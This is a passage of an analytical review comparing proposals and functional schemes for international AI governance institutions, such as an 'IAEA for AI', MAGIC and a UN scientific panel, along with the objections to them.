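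Critics of the model doubt that standards could keep up with AI, or that states would join and comply. Conditional market access could encourage states to join, and another option is to start where cooperation is already easier. According to research by von Ingersleben that Maas and Villalobos cite, technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to agree on ethical standards in international organizations.

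Roberts and colleagues note that standards bodies mainly try to make rules consistent so that companies can expand, and that companies have the least to gain from strict protections. Rivals may therefore find it easiest to cooperate in the organizations least likely to produce demanding rules.

### Enforcement of standards or restrictions

The enforcement model covers institutions meant to prevent people from producing, spreading or irresponsibly deploying a dangerous or illegal technology. Their tools include bans, export controls, inspections, licences and registers of important materials. Maas and Villalobos also include confidence-building measures, which make each state's activities more transparent to other states.

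This is the largest group of proposals, and many of them copy the IAEA. They differ widely in ambition. Balwit briefly discusses a registry of advanced AI chips, which an international agency might run. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants an agency that would approve the deployment of AI systems and new training runs above a certain size. Turchin and others describe a United Nations control agency that would be "functionally equivalent to a world government" for containing AI.

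Gutierrez proposes an unusually detailed design. Member states would meet in a forum and decide by supermajority, with technical advice from a secretariat and an outside board of experts. The organization could issue "red notices" about dangerous systems, an idea borrowed from Interpol. Member states could bring complaints to an arbitration board, where AI developers could also contest notices.

Many critics attack the comparison with nuclear weapons, but other objections don't depend on it. Drexel and Depp argue that such intense oversight would be prohibitively hard to negotiate even if it worked technically. Howard thinks it would be undesirable because central control over access to frontier AI would favour already powerful companies and criminals willing to steal models.

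Some proposals are designed to limit these problems. Chesterman's agency would have a narrow mandate and step up enforcement gradually. Its main red line would be weaponized AI, including systems that humans might be unable to control. Gutierrez's arbitration board would give developers some protection against arbitrary decisions. Neither proposal addresses Howard's deeper worry, because a fair procedure can still leave a few companies with all the most capable systems.

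### Stabilization and emergency response

These institutions try to keep a new technology, or an emergency, from damaging social stability or international peace. They may look for weaknesses in advance, warn states about incidents and coordinate the response, or reduce the risk of states entering a conflict by accident. A common precedent is the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central bankers, finance ministries and financial regulators. Maas and Villalobos suggest two others that the AI literature had not yet used: the World Health Organization's procedure for declaring an international health emergency, and the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

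The review lists only two proposals for this model. Pauwels describes a Global Foresight Observatory, where many kinds of participants would prepare together for the effects of new technologies. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, propose a Geotechnology Stability Board. It would coordinate national regulators, stop companies from exploiting differences between jurisdictions, and perhaps govern open-source AI, including by blocking uploads of highly dangerous models.

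Maas and Villalobos had little criticism to review because there were so few proposals, so they offer their own. They argue that once a dangerous system is in use, an international response may be too slow or too difficult to organize, especially if the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. This is a strong objection to relying on emergency response alone. It is a weaker objection to early warning, since a report of a small incident could help other countries prevent a larger one. It also does not apply to the Board's power to block uploads, which is preventive.

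### International joint research

In this model, states pool resources to solve a common problem or reach a common goal. In most such institutions, members would develop a technology together so that they need not race each other for it. Others would speed up safety research. Some would also forbid everyone else from doing the same work.

The phrase "CERN for AI" usually suggests openness. Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence uses it for a collaboration in which participants freely share data and knowledge. LAION, an open-source AI network, wants the United States and its allies to build a shared supercomputing facility with at least 100,000 advanced processors.

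*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The consortium's members would enforce a global moratorium on all other advanced AI development, while work on narrower systems could continue. In the version that Maas and Villalobos review, which they attribute to Miotti, the moratorium covers systems above a set amount of computing power, and the consortium shares breakthroughs only after demonstrating that they are safe.

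*Taking control* (2023) places MAGIC in a wider set of policies against extinction risk and adds security details such as closed facilities, an isolated network and staff clearances. It also extends the benefits of safe AI to the whole world, while Hausenloy and colleagues would share them equitably among the states that sign. And it makes MAGIC itself responsible for preventing illegal development by others, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues describe a moratorium that the member states enforce.

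The obvious political objection to MAGIC is that governments and companies with leading AI projects would have to give them up. Hausenloy and colleagues present MAGIC as a possible end state, and deliberately leave aside whether giving up these projects is feasible and what rules it would require. Dewey, who had earlier suggested a similar monopoly, conceded that it might be politically intractable.

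Kaushik and Korda make a different criticism of large government projects on AI safety. The Manhattan Project had a single goal, building an atomic bomb, but researchers disagree about what making AI safe means. A more dispersed project might cope better with this disagreement. Maas and Villalobos cite Stix's plan for a European "megaproject" in which a central headquarters would provide shared resources and a network of affiliated laboratories would do most of the research. Such a network could pursue several approaches at once, though it would also have more places from which a dangerous model could leak.

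### Distribution of benefits or access

The last model covers institutions that provide a technology, or its benefits, to states or people who lack them for geographic, economic or other reasons. If the technology can be misused, these institutions usually attach conditions to access.

Stafford and Trager explain why a state with a clear lead in transformative AI might want to share the technology. If other countries have little hope of catching up, they can agree to stop racing in return for technology they could not easily have built, and the leader secures its lead. They call this the "Hopeless Laggard effect", and propose an international institution to pass on knowledge, as one of the IAEA's networks does for countries starting nuclear programmes. The agreement depends on a clear leader, because a country that thinks it can catch up has less reason to accept.

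This group also includes the US National Security Commission's proposal for an International Digital Democracy Initiative, through which allies would fund the adoption of AI in line with democratic values. Like the previous proposal, it would share technology, but its purpose would be to spread a particular kind of AI rather than to end a race.

The main difficulty, as with the Frontier AI Collaborative, is sharing AI without spreading dangerous capabilities. To avoid that risk, Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader share the wealth AI produces but keep the technology. However, recipients would not learn to build or adapt AI from receiving money, so they would remain dependent.

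Maas and Villalobos also expect disputes about who makes the decisions. They cite Veale and others, who describe a "paradox of participation" in projects that promise AI for good, where people from the Global South take part superficially but lack the resources or reforms that would give them real influence. An institution that decides which countries deserve access is clearly open to that criticism.

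### How many proposals are there?

The current version of the review gives totals of 35 common examples, 24 underexplored examples and 49 proposals. The September 2023 announcement gave 33, 22 and 47, with "more than" before the 33. Anyone quoting these numbers should check the version, because later authors still cite the older one, including Roberts and colleagues, who cite the version of 22 September 2023.

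Maas and Villalobos do not explain how they counted proposals, but the totals suggest that they counted a proposal listed under two models only once. The summary table that accompanied the older version has 48 entries for proposals. It lists one institution, the Advanced AI Governance Organization of Ho and colleagues, under both coordination and enforcement, so it contains 47 distinct proposals. The current text also describes two scientific bodies missing from that table, the Global AI Observatory and a panel that Bremmer and Suleyman propose, which brings the total to 49.

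The counts in the table near the start of this section follow slightly different rules and add up to 54. Each separately described institution or agreement counts as one proposal, except that a package under one treaty counts only once, as do the different versions of the Intergovernmental Panel on AI. Two agencies with the same name count separately if different people proposed them. The total covers 53 distinct proposals because the Governance Organization counts under both of its models. Most of the difference from 49 is in the enforcement group, where the older table uses one entry for several agencies with the same name or abbreviation.

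Enforcement and joint research account for 30 of the 54 entries. The enforcement count is somewhat inflated, because four of its 19 entries are confidence-building arrangements, such as a code of conduct for states, and Maas and Villalobos say these arrangements lack distinct institutions. Enforcement would still be the largest group without them. The counts measure only how often each kind of proposal appeared in writing. A single article can add several entries, and a campaign group's brief suggestion counts as much as a detailed plan.

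### Proposals that cross the boundaries

A larger problem is that many proposals perform the functions of more than one model. Maas and Villalobos state no rule for these cases and treat similar ones differently. They divide Bremmer and Suleyman's ideas among three models: the scientific panel under scientific consensus-building, a bilateral regime between the United States and China under enforcement, and the Geotechnology Stability Board under stabilization. Whitfield's proposal for a UN framework convention on AI also has several parts, including an inspectorate, a parliamentary assembly and a scientific panel, but Maas and Villalobos place all of it under enforcement. If they had divided it the same way, the panel would have counted as scientific consensus-building.

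The Global AI Observatory has the opposite problem, since it is one institution with functions from several models. Its incident database could support early warning, its registry resembles an enforcement tool, and its model laws would help coordinate regulation. Maas and Villalobos mention these activities but list the Observatory only under scientific consensus-building. A government looking for an incident database under emergency response would not find it.

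The review lists MAGIC only under joint research, although it notes there that some research institutions would also exclude everyone else from the field. In the 2024 talk, Maas lists MAGIC under both enforcement and joint research. The talk's classification seems better, especially for the version in *Taking control*, where the consortium itself would act against illegal development. Maas co-wrote the scheme and still sorted the same proposal differently within about a year, so other people are unlikely to agree on every case.

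Packages have remained common since the review. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarizes Belfield's proposal for four institutions that would work together: domestic regulation tied to computing power, an IAEA-style agency, an agreement on secure chips, and a partnership of allied governments and companies to build frontier AI. Filing the whole package under enforcement would hide the partnership, but dividing it would hide the connections that Belfield considers important. It is probably best to have one entry for the package and others for its parts.

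Another option is to separate what an agreement covers from how it is implemented. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, a website that draws on the review and other comparisons, has seven "building blocks". Some are subjects for cooperation, such as red lines, safety standards and emergency response. Compliance mechanisms and institutional arrangements are separate categories. An incident database could then appear under emergency response, whichever institution ran it.

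### Vague proposals and four hybrids

Maas and Villalobos found most of the proposals too vague to compare directly, which makes it matter more that proposals cross the boundaries between models. Gutierrez specifies a voting rule and a way to appeal, while many others give little more than a purpose and a precedent.

Maas and Villalobos also suggest that designers could borrow the best features of several models, and they outline four hybrids:

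- A comprehensive scientific consortium would combine scientific consensus-building, joint research and the sharing of scientific benefits.
- A full-spectrum consensus-building forum would combine scientific and political consensus-building, and perhaps emergency response.
- An integrated regulator would coordinate policy and also monitor and verify compliance.
- A centralized control institution would combine limits on proliferation and exports with control over access, and perhaps monitoring.

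The review offers these four hybrids as subjects for research and does not claim that the list is complete. The integrated regulator is barely a hybrid, because the review's definition of policy coordination already allows for monitoring and enforcement. That overlap is why the Advanced AI Governance Organization appears twice. The consensus-building forum describes the Global AI Observatory fairly well, apart from the observatory's registry and model laws. MAGIC matches none of the four, since none combines doing research with banning everyone else from doing it, although several writers had already proposed that combination.

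Maas went further in 2024 and sketched one possible design. It could be a single institution with several functions and majority voting, or two or more institutions with complementary functions and strong coordination. A binding treaty would establish mechanisms for monitoring and enforcement, and states would take two to five years to negotiate it. Every major state that can build advanced AI, or is home to companies that can, would have to sign it.

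Roberts and colleagues doubt that states will accept anything so ambitious. States see AI as a source of economic and military advantage, which makes them less willing to trust one another, and existing international institutions already have overlapping mandates and make decisions slowly. Roberts and colleagues therefore recommend giving existing institutions more capacity and coordinating them better. Much of that work would fall outside the seven models as Maas and Villalobos applied them, because it would not create a new institution to classify.

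## Do the functional schemes divide the work in the same way?

Maas and Villalobos reviewed the four institutions that Ho and colleagues designed and classified them using their own seven models. The Commission on Frontier AI comes under scientific consensus-building, the Frontier AI Collaborative under benefits and access, and the AI Safety Project under joint research. The Advanced AI Governance Organization comes under two models, coordination for its standards and enforcement for its monitoring. Political consensus-building and emergency response have no counterpart among the four.

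The two schemes match less closely when compared by function instead of by institution. Ho and colleagues count the OECD and the G7 among the bodies already building consensus on opportunities and risks, and the seven-model review lists both as examples of political consensus-building. The four-model scheme therefore includes some political consensus-building, but its only new institution for this purpose is a panel of experts, which would not give governments a place to negotiate.

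The schemes also classify the development of advanced AI differently. Ho and colleagues assign it to the Collaborative, which would share the systems it built. In the seven-model scheme, developing a technology together normally counts as joint research, yet Maas and Villalobos put the whole Collaborative under benefits and access. That classification fits a Collaborative that buys access from AI companies, much as Gavi negotiates vaccine contracts, but one that trained its own models would have more in common with the joint laboratories.

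None of the four institutions that Ho and colleagues describe handles emergency response, such as warning states about incidents or coordinating a response. Their closest objective is managing geopolitical risk factors, which overlaps with Maas and Villalobos's stabilization model because that model includes preventing accidental military conflict. But Ho and colleagues pursue this objective mainly by monitoring compliance and controlling inputs.

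### Two more schemes, from 2024

*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 Carnegie Endowment working paper by Klein and Patrick, reduces the functions in earlier proposals to four: building scientific understanding, setting standards and harmonizing regulations, sharing access and benefits, and promoting collective security. Klein and Patrick expect several institutions to work on each function, for instance a UN agency alongside a club of like-minded states. Ho and colleagues propose roughly the opposite, a Governance Organization that would handle several functions alone.

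The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a High-level Advisory Body of experts, ranks seven functions by "institutional hardness", from scientific assessment up to compliance and accountability. Commenters on the interim report said that harder functions such as verification and enforcement would first need treaty obligations, and that the case for giving an institution these functions had not yet been made.

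The table below compares the four schemes. The last column gives the UN ranks, where 7 is the hardest. A dash means that a scheme has no separate place for the function. Some placements are approximate because the schemes use different terms.

| Function | Four-model scheme | Seven-model review | Regime-complex paper | UN list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus-building | Scientific understanding | Horizon-scanning and scientific consensus (1) |
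| Build political agreement | Partly the Commission | Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Standards | Norm elaboration (7) |
| Set and harmonize standards | Governance Organization | Coordination | Standards | Interoperability (2); standards and risk management (3) |
| Help states apply standards | Governance Organization | Coordination | Standards; access | – |
| Monitor compliance | Governance Organization | Coordination; enforcement | Standards; collective security | Reporting and peer review (6); compliance (7) |
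| Control inputs | Governance Organization | Enforcement | Collective security | – |
| Build confidence between rival states | – | Enforcement; stabilization | Collective security | – |
| Warn of emergencies and respond | – | Stabilization | Collective security; scientific understanding | – |
| Do research together | Safety Project; Collaborative | Joint research | Mainly access | Cross-border training and testing of models (4) |
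| Share access and benefits | Collaborative | Benefits and access | Access | Development and use (4); data, computing power and talent (5) |

### Why monitoring has no fixed place

The schemes differ most on monitoring. Ho and colleagues assign it to the organization that sets the standards, while Maas and Villalobos allow it under both coordination and enforcement. Klein and Patrick divide it by purpose and by how intrusive it is. They put self-reporting and peer review under standards, and inspections for dangerous uses of AI under collective security.

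Klein and Patrick take their examples of the milder kind from outside technology. Countries assess one another's human rights records through the UN Human Rights Council, and members of the International Labour Organization submit regular assessments of their own compliance. Klein and Patrick think similar arrangements for AI may be feasible even among countries that are not like-minded, and can improve compliance with standards that are not legally binding.

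The Advisory Body's list is less encouraging. Reporting and peer review rank sixth of seven for hardness, and according to the feedback, reporting is among the functions that would need a treaty first. The Financial Action Task Force reviews countries' rules without a treaty, which is good evidence that one is not always necessary. However, Klein and Patrick explain that its ratings matter because banks tend to do less business with blacklisted countries. Peer review of AI rules would probably need similar pressure to have the same effect.

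### One precedent, several functions

The schemes also classify research differently, depending on its purpose. Ho and colleagues use CERN as a template for safety research. Klein and Patrick mention CERN mainly under access, because they want richer and poorer countries to do research together so that the poorer ones can develop their own AI. They also discuss a CERN-like laboratory under scientific understanding, but they would first check whether gaps in existing research justify the expense. Maas and Villalobos give joint research a separate model, which is reasonable for a review that had eleven such proposals to classify.

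Klein and Patrick's scheme puts early warning in two places. They want the scientific body to alert the world to emerging dangers in real time, as the Financial Stability Board does for finance, and they also cite the Board as a precedent for crisis response, under collective security. The overlap is sensible, since the people who follow the science are likely to notice a new danger first. But it means that a government could use the same label for a scientific panel whether or not it had an early warning role.

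Collective security differs from the other three categories because it is a goal rather than a task such as setting standards. Ho and colleagues separate goals from tasks. They treat managing geopolitical risk as an objective and then ask which functions serve it. Klein and Patrick group together everything that serves the goal, from hotlines between rivals to export controls on chips. These tools can work against each other. Klein and Patrick point out that Western governments would need export controls that deprive China of important technology while somehow also giving it a reason to behave responsibly.

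Even benefit sharing, which appears in every column of the table, takes different forms. It can mean helping poorer countries, as Gavi does, or giving countries access to technology on certain conditions. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, states without nuclear weapons may obtain civilian nuclear technology if they accept safeguards. Klein and Patrick doubt that conditions could be as strict for AI. Countries that wanted civilian nuclear energy had no other supplier, whereas a country that disliked Western conditions on AI might turn to China.

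Klein and Patrick add a third possibility, which is payment for something that poorer countries provide. AI companies need more varied data, and much of it would come from people who may see little of the profit. The precedent is the Nagoya Protocol of 2010, which requires users of a country's genetic resources to share the benefits, for example through royalties. They admit that the comparison is difficult because international law treats natural resources as belonging to states, while there is less agreement about data. A fund that compensates data suppliers would be a very different institution from one that gives aid, but all the schemes in the table would put both in the same row.

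### What changes when the precedent comes first

Microsoft approached the subject from the other end. For Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), the company invited people who had studied or worked in existing institutions to a workshop and published their case studies. The cases were ICAO, CERN, the IAEA, the IPCC and a group of financial bodies that included the Financial Action Task Force and the Financial Stability Board. Only then did it identify the functions that mattered for AI:

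- monitoring and managing globally significant safety and security risks;
- setting common standards and helping to apply them consistently;
- building technical understanding and scientific consensus;
- improving access to the resources that people need to develop AI and benefit from it.

These are almost the same four functions that Klein and Patrick chose. Microsoft finds all of them in the IAEA except scientific consensus, which only the IPCC represents. CERN appears only under access, because it gives researchers from many countries shared equipment. From its study of precedents, Microsoft concluded that people should worry less about which institution is the best analogy and more about which functions AI needs.

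That result is not quite independent support for functional schemes. Microsoft looked for functions that were both present in its cases and relevant to AI, so it already had some idea of what AI needed. Its choice of cases also limited which functions it could find. It commissioned no case study of a general political forum such as the G20, and its list has no separate function for building political agreement.

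Precedents supply working methods that a list of functions leaves out. Rules against money laundering require banks to know their customers and track large transactions. Microsoft suggests that companies renting out computing power should similarly track customers who use enough of it to train a highly capable model, and perhaps report them to their home government. In the four-model scheme this would count as controlling inputs, which is not one of Microsoft's four functions. Microsoft itself rents out computing power, so it has a stake in how such a rule would work.

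In the case studies, Microsoft also describes two ways that functions can come together. A single institution can take on more functions as it gains expertise and influence, as the IAEA did, or several bodies can divide the work and coordinate, as they do in finance. Microsoft finds the second more common among later institutions. A functional scheme can describe either arrangement but gives no reason to expect one over the other.

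Microsoft then assesses what each function would do for states, using political scientist Robert Keohane's three purposes of international institutions. Institutions can help information flow, give states more to lose by breaking rules, or make cooperation easier. Microsoft marks all four functions as improving information and easing cooperation, but only two as giving states more to lose by breaking rules. This is a useful check on proposals that copy an inspectorate when the problem is that states lack information.

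### Lessons sector by sector

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) uses precedents from a wider range of fields. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. It takes one main lesson from each sector:

- Nuclear safety combines strict inspections with technical help.
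- Climate governance relies on repeated scientific assessments.
- International trade has a system for settling disputes.
- Public health has procedures for reporting outbreaks and responding quickly.
- Aviation and shipping have common standards, audits and accident investigations.

The comparison table has no separate rows for dispute settlement or accident investigation. The seven-model review has little on settling disputes apart from Gutierrez's arbitration board, and Maas and Villalobos cite the World Trade Organization as an example of a regulator rather than a body that settles disputes. Starting from institutions that already work can therefore reveal functions that writers on AI have overlooked, but it can also hide others. The five sectors include no partnership like Gavi, so technology sharing appears there only as the IAEA's technical help, although the World Internet Conference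 discusses fair access to AI at length elsewhere.

A bigger difficulty is that the sources draw different lessons from the same precedent. The World Internet Conference takes the IPCC as an example of governance that adapts as the science changes. Klein and Patrick see its pace as a problem, because its main assessments come out only every six or seven years and a report on AI would be out of date before the next one. They suggest continual updates and several specialized panels, like the three that advise on the ozone layer. Similarly, the sector-by-sector account treats the World Health Organization as a model of rapid response, while Klein and Patrick say that COVID-19 showed an urgent need for a better system to detect outbreaks.

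Klein and Patrick are more convincing on both points because they set out each precedent's limitations as well as its attractions. The World Internet Conference mostly describes what the institutions do well, though it warns that AI governance cannot simply copy them because AI spans many fields and its risks are less clearly bounded. It addresses the fast pace of AI development by starting from the problem and proposing new mechanisms, including early warning, regular updates of safety standards, and shared tools for testing models.

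### Testing and red lines in later schemes

Shared testing has become more prominent since 2023, but the schemes still don't agree on where it belongs. The Advisory Body lists cross-border model testing as part of one function. Microsoft wants a network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that study and test advanced models, to agree on methods and standards. The World Internet Conference proposes regular joint tests of the most capable models, with published results. The four-model scheme splits evaluation between safety research and monitoring, so a joint testing body would belong partly to the Safety Project and partly to the Governance Organization.

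Differences between US and EU rules show the need for common measurements. When Microsoft published its volume, the United States required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the EU presumed that models above 10²⁵ posed systemic risk. A model between the two thresholds could face extra scrutiny in the EU but not in the United States. The thresholds don't measure danger directly, so Microsoft expects capability tests to supplement or replace them.

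The Future of Life Institute's building blocks separate compliance mechanisms from rules, and red lines from safety standards. In the seven-model scheme, a ban and the inspections that support it would normally both come under enforcement. Separating the ban from the inspections lets an analyst record that states agree on what to prohibit but not on how to check compliance. The institute's list has blocks for emergency response and benefit sharing but none named for scientific consensus, which presumably comes under technical cooperation.

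### The divisions that recur

All four schemes in the table include scientific assessment, standards and access, as does Microsoft's list. These functions are fairly easy to separate because they require different things from states. A scientific panel requires states to share information and nominate or accept experts. Standards require them to change their own rules, and sharing access usually requires some of them to pay or give up an advantage.

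The schemes are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Maas and Villalobos reviewed the four-model paper, Klein and Patrick consolidated functions from earlier proposals, and the Future of Life Institute drew on Maas and Villalobos. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, also served on the UN Advisory Body in a personal capacity. People who read the same proposals and consider the same few precedents are likely to produce similar lists.

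The other divisions depend more on each author's purpose. Ho and colleagues were designing institutions, so they grouped functions that one body could perform together, such as setting standards and checking compliance. Maas and Villalobos were sorting a literature full of proposals for inspectorates and joint laboratories, and gave each its own model. Klein and Patrick wanted to know how rivalry between major powers would limit cooperation, which helps explain why they grouped arms control, export controls and crisis response together. The Advisory Body ranked its functions by hardness, which is more useful for judging what states might accept than for deciding which functions belong in the same institution.

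## Where does an "IAEA for AI" belong?

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" may want an inspectorate, a standards body or an aid programme, because the International Atomic Energy Agency is all of these. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) quotes the two aims in the agency's statute. One is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". The other is to ensure, as far as the agency can, that the help it provides or supervises does not serve a military purpose. A proposal for AI can copy the agency's promotional role, its inspection role or both.

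### One agency under four models

In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos cite the IAEA, or some part of its work, under four of their seven models.

| Part of the IAEA's work | What it involves | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Setting standards for the safe use of nuclear energy | Coordination |
| Safeguards | Checking that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons | Enforcement |
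| Early notification | Passing on warnings of nuclear accidents, under a 1986 convention | Stabilization |
| Fuel bank | Holding a reserve of reactor fuel for member states | Benefits and access |
| Safety and security network | Passing knowledge from experienced nuclear countries to new ones | Benefits and access |

They list the IAEA as a whole under coordination, presumably because of its standards. Their definition of coordination includes helping states carry out agreed policies, but they mention the IAEA's advisory missions on security only when they cite a critic of the enforcement model.

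In nuclear governance, "safeguards" are checks that material is not diverted to weapons, while preventing reactor accidents is called "safety". Belfield uses "safeguards" for both. The AI safeguards in Belfield's paper consist mostly of agreed methods for testing models and protecting them from theft. These are closer to the IAEA's guidance on safety and security than to its inspections for diverted uranium.

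Borrowing the IAEA statute's wording does not settle where an "IAEA for AI" belongs either. Nindler, who proposed an International Enforcement Agency for AI research, and Belfield both adapt the statute's sentence about peace, health and prosperity. Nindler keeps the ban on military use and suggests that the UN Security Council could back the agency with force in extreme cases. Belfield replaces the ban with a duty to ensure that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI in an unsafe or insecure way. That duty is much wider than the original ban, which covers only help provided through the agency.

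### Four proposals on one list

Belfield dates the idea of an IAEA for AI to mid-2023, but at least two detailed versions are older, Nindler's from 2019 and Simon Chesterman's from 2021. Chesterman's version and three later proposals with similar names or models make a useful test:

- Chesterman's International Artificial Intelligence Agency would draw up safety standards, trace whoever was responsible for "rogue" AI, share information about such systems and give early notice of emergencies. Chesterman suggests learning from the IAEA's Board of Governors, which oversees that agency continuously, while its General Conference meets once a year.
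- Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an authority for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, in 2023. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely companies deploy a system.
- Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel's International Agency for AI, also from 2023, would convene experts and develop tools to help find technical and governance solutions for safe and peaceful AI.
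- Belfield's International AI Agency would set standards, monitor and inspect AI projects, and promote research and access, for example by helping countries to build skills and computing infrastructure.

The table below compares the four agencies on the functions used earlier to compare the schemes. It leaves out control of inputs and confidence-building between rivals, which none of the four would clearly do, and adds two new functions. The first three columns follow the short descriptions by Maas and Villalobos, and the last follows Belfield's paper. A dash means that the description does not mention the function, not that it rules the function out.

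| Function | Chesterman | Altman and others | Marcus and Reuel | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | – | – | Unclear | – |
| Build political agreement | – | – | Unclear | – |
| Set safety standards | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Help states apply standards | – | – | Unclear | Unclear |
| Monitor compliance | Unclear | Yes | – | Yes |
| Warn of emergencies | Yes | – | – | – |
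| Do research together | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Share access and benefits | – | – | – | Yes |
| Restrict deployment (added) | Unclear | Yes | – | No |
| Trace those responsible (added) | Yes | – | – | – |

No function has a "yes" in all four columns. Belfield's agency shares one clear function with each of the others: standards with Chesterman's, monitoring with the OpenAI proposal, and research with Marcus and Reuel's. The three older proposals share no clear function with one another. Some of this is due to length, since a forty-page paper has room to describe more functions than a blog post.

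Maas and Villalobos place Chesterman's agency and the OpenAI proposal under enforcement, but they place Marcus and Reuel's agency under political consensus-building and norm-setting, a model for which they never cite the IAEA. That placement is defensible, but Marcus and Reuel's agency would convene experts to develop tools, so it could equally well go under joint research. Belfield's agency, which is too recent for the review, would fall under four of its models: coordination, enforcement, joint research, and benefits and access.

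Even the proposals that include monitoring differ on how it would work. Altman and colleagues want an authority that can itself limit the deployment of a system. Belfield leaves that decision to national regulators and would have the agency start by checking that companies have published the safety policies they promised. Remote checks on chips and audits of the largest data centres might follow. Under a separate agreement, exporting countries would deny advanced chips to states that failed to comply. Belfield's agency would monitor companies and their facilities, while the body designed by Trager and colleagues would certify states, a difference Belfield treats as one of degree.

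### One name, several institutions

Several of the names and abbreviations in this literature refer to more than one proposal:

- IAIO can mean Erdélyi and Goldsmith's International AI Organisation, a forum that would rely on soft law, or the certifying body of Trager and colleagues.
- IAIA can mean Chesterman's agency, Belfield's, or one that Guest proposed on the basis of an earlier idea of Karnofsky's. It can also mean the International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, a set of rules to stop autonomous weapons from causing accidental escalation. Its proposers took the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a precedent, and it would not need an agency.
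- "International Agency for AI" is the full name of both Guest's agency and Marcus and Reuel's, though they abbreviate it differently. Guest wants extensive verification through devices on chips and visits to sites, which is nothing like a meeting of experts.
- "International AI Safety Agency" is PauseAI's name for a body that would approve large training runs. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, use the same name for an agency that a new treaty would create, on the pattern of the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

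The Elders also want an institution like the IAEA to make sure that poorer countries share in AI's benefits. Maas and Villalobos put this idea under benefits and access and the first under enforcement, so the Elders appear under two models, with the IAEA as the precedent in both.

### Can the comparison help without a close fit?

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language works that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "IAEA", "arms control" and "atoms for peace", then checked their reference lists for more. The review includes works that are mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. It excludes those that discuss the analogy without engaging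 with a nuclear case or theory, make no recommendations, or only argue for extending existing law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

The 43 works fall into four problem areas:

1. The early development of a transformative technology. Several authors study the 1940s, when scientists and governments first tried to control atomic energy.
2. International security and strategy. One proposal adapts nuclear deterrence, so that states would hold back from seeking dominance through AI because rivals could sabotage their systems.
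3. International institutions and agreements, including the IAEA and arms control treaties.
4. Domestic safety regulation, with lessons from nuclear regulators, liability law and the reporting of accidents.

Only the third area is about institutions like the IAEA, so someone who compares AI with nuclear technology may not be proposing an international agency.

Hatz's central finding is that authors use the analogy in ways that do not require the two technologies to be closely alike. They borrow concepts from nuclear strategy, learn what to avoid, and point to radical plans that governments once took seriously. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is both a radical plan of this kind and a lesson in what to avoid. This American proposal would have given an international authority a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt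 to cement US dominance, and that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. This lesson is about how rivals bargain, so it does not depend on technical similarities between AI and nuclear technology.

The finding is sound within limits, but Hatz's selection rules made it more likely. They would have excluded a short article that dismissed the analogy without studying a nuclear case, so the sample consists largely of authors who had already found some use for the comparison. The finding also does not support copying the IAEA. Hatz treats the many criticisms of an "IAEA for AI" as examples of the analogy's value as a warning, and reports that many authors consider it inappropriate to replicate any single existing institution. Someone who wants to borrow the IAEA's inspections still has to show that AI resembles nuclear technology in the respects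 that make inspection work.

### What the objections apply to

Critics often attack the whole analogy when their arguments apply to only one or two of the IAEA's functions. Kaushik and Korda oppose a "wholesale ban" on dangerous AI and compare indiscriminate regulation of AI to regulating the concept of nuclear fission. This is a good argument against an agency with authority over all AI, because AI has uses across the economy. It is much weaker against the proposals in the table. OpenAI's proposal concerns superintelligence, and Belfield's covers only the largest models, which in 2024 meant those trained with around 10²⁶ operations.

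Stewart's narrower and more damaging objection is that IAEA-style safeguards would not work for AI systems, which are digital and hard to detect. Nuclear inspectors can measure a stock of uranium and check it against the records, but a trained model is a file that people can copy.

Belfield replies that training a model is a tangible process, even though the finished model is intangible. If past trends continued, the largest training run of 2030 would use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's and draw about 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. The AI chip supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on three companies or fewer.

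This reply works for training new frontier models, but not for what happens afterwards. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through its hardware, concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites reduced the need for huge data centres. Ho and colleagues cite estimates suggesting that improvements in algorithms and hardware have been reducing this need, at least for models of a fixed ability.

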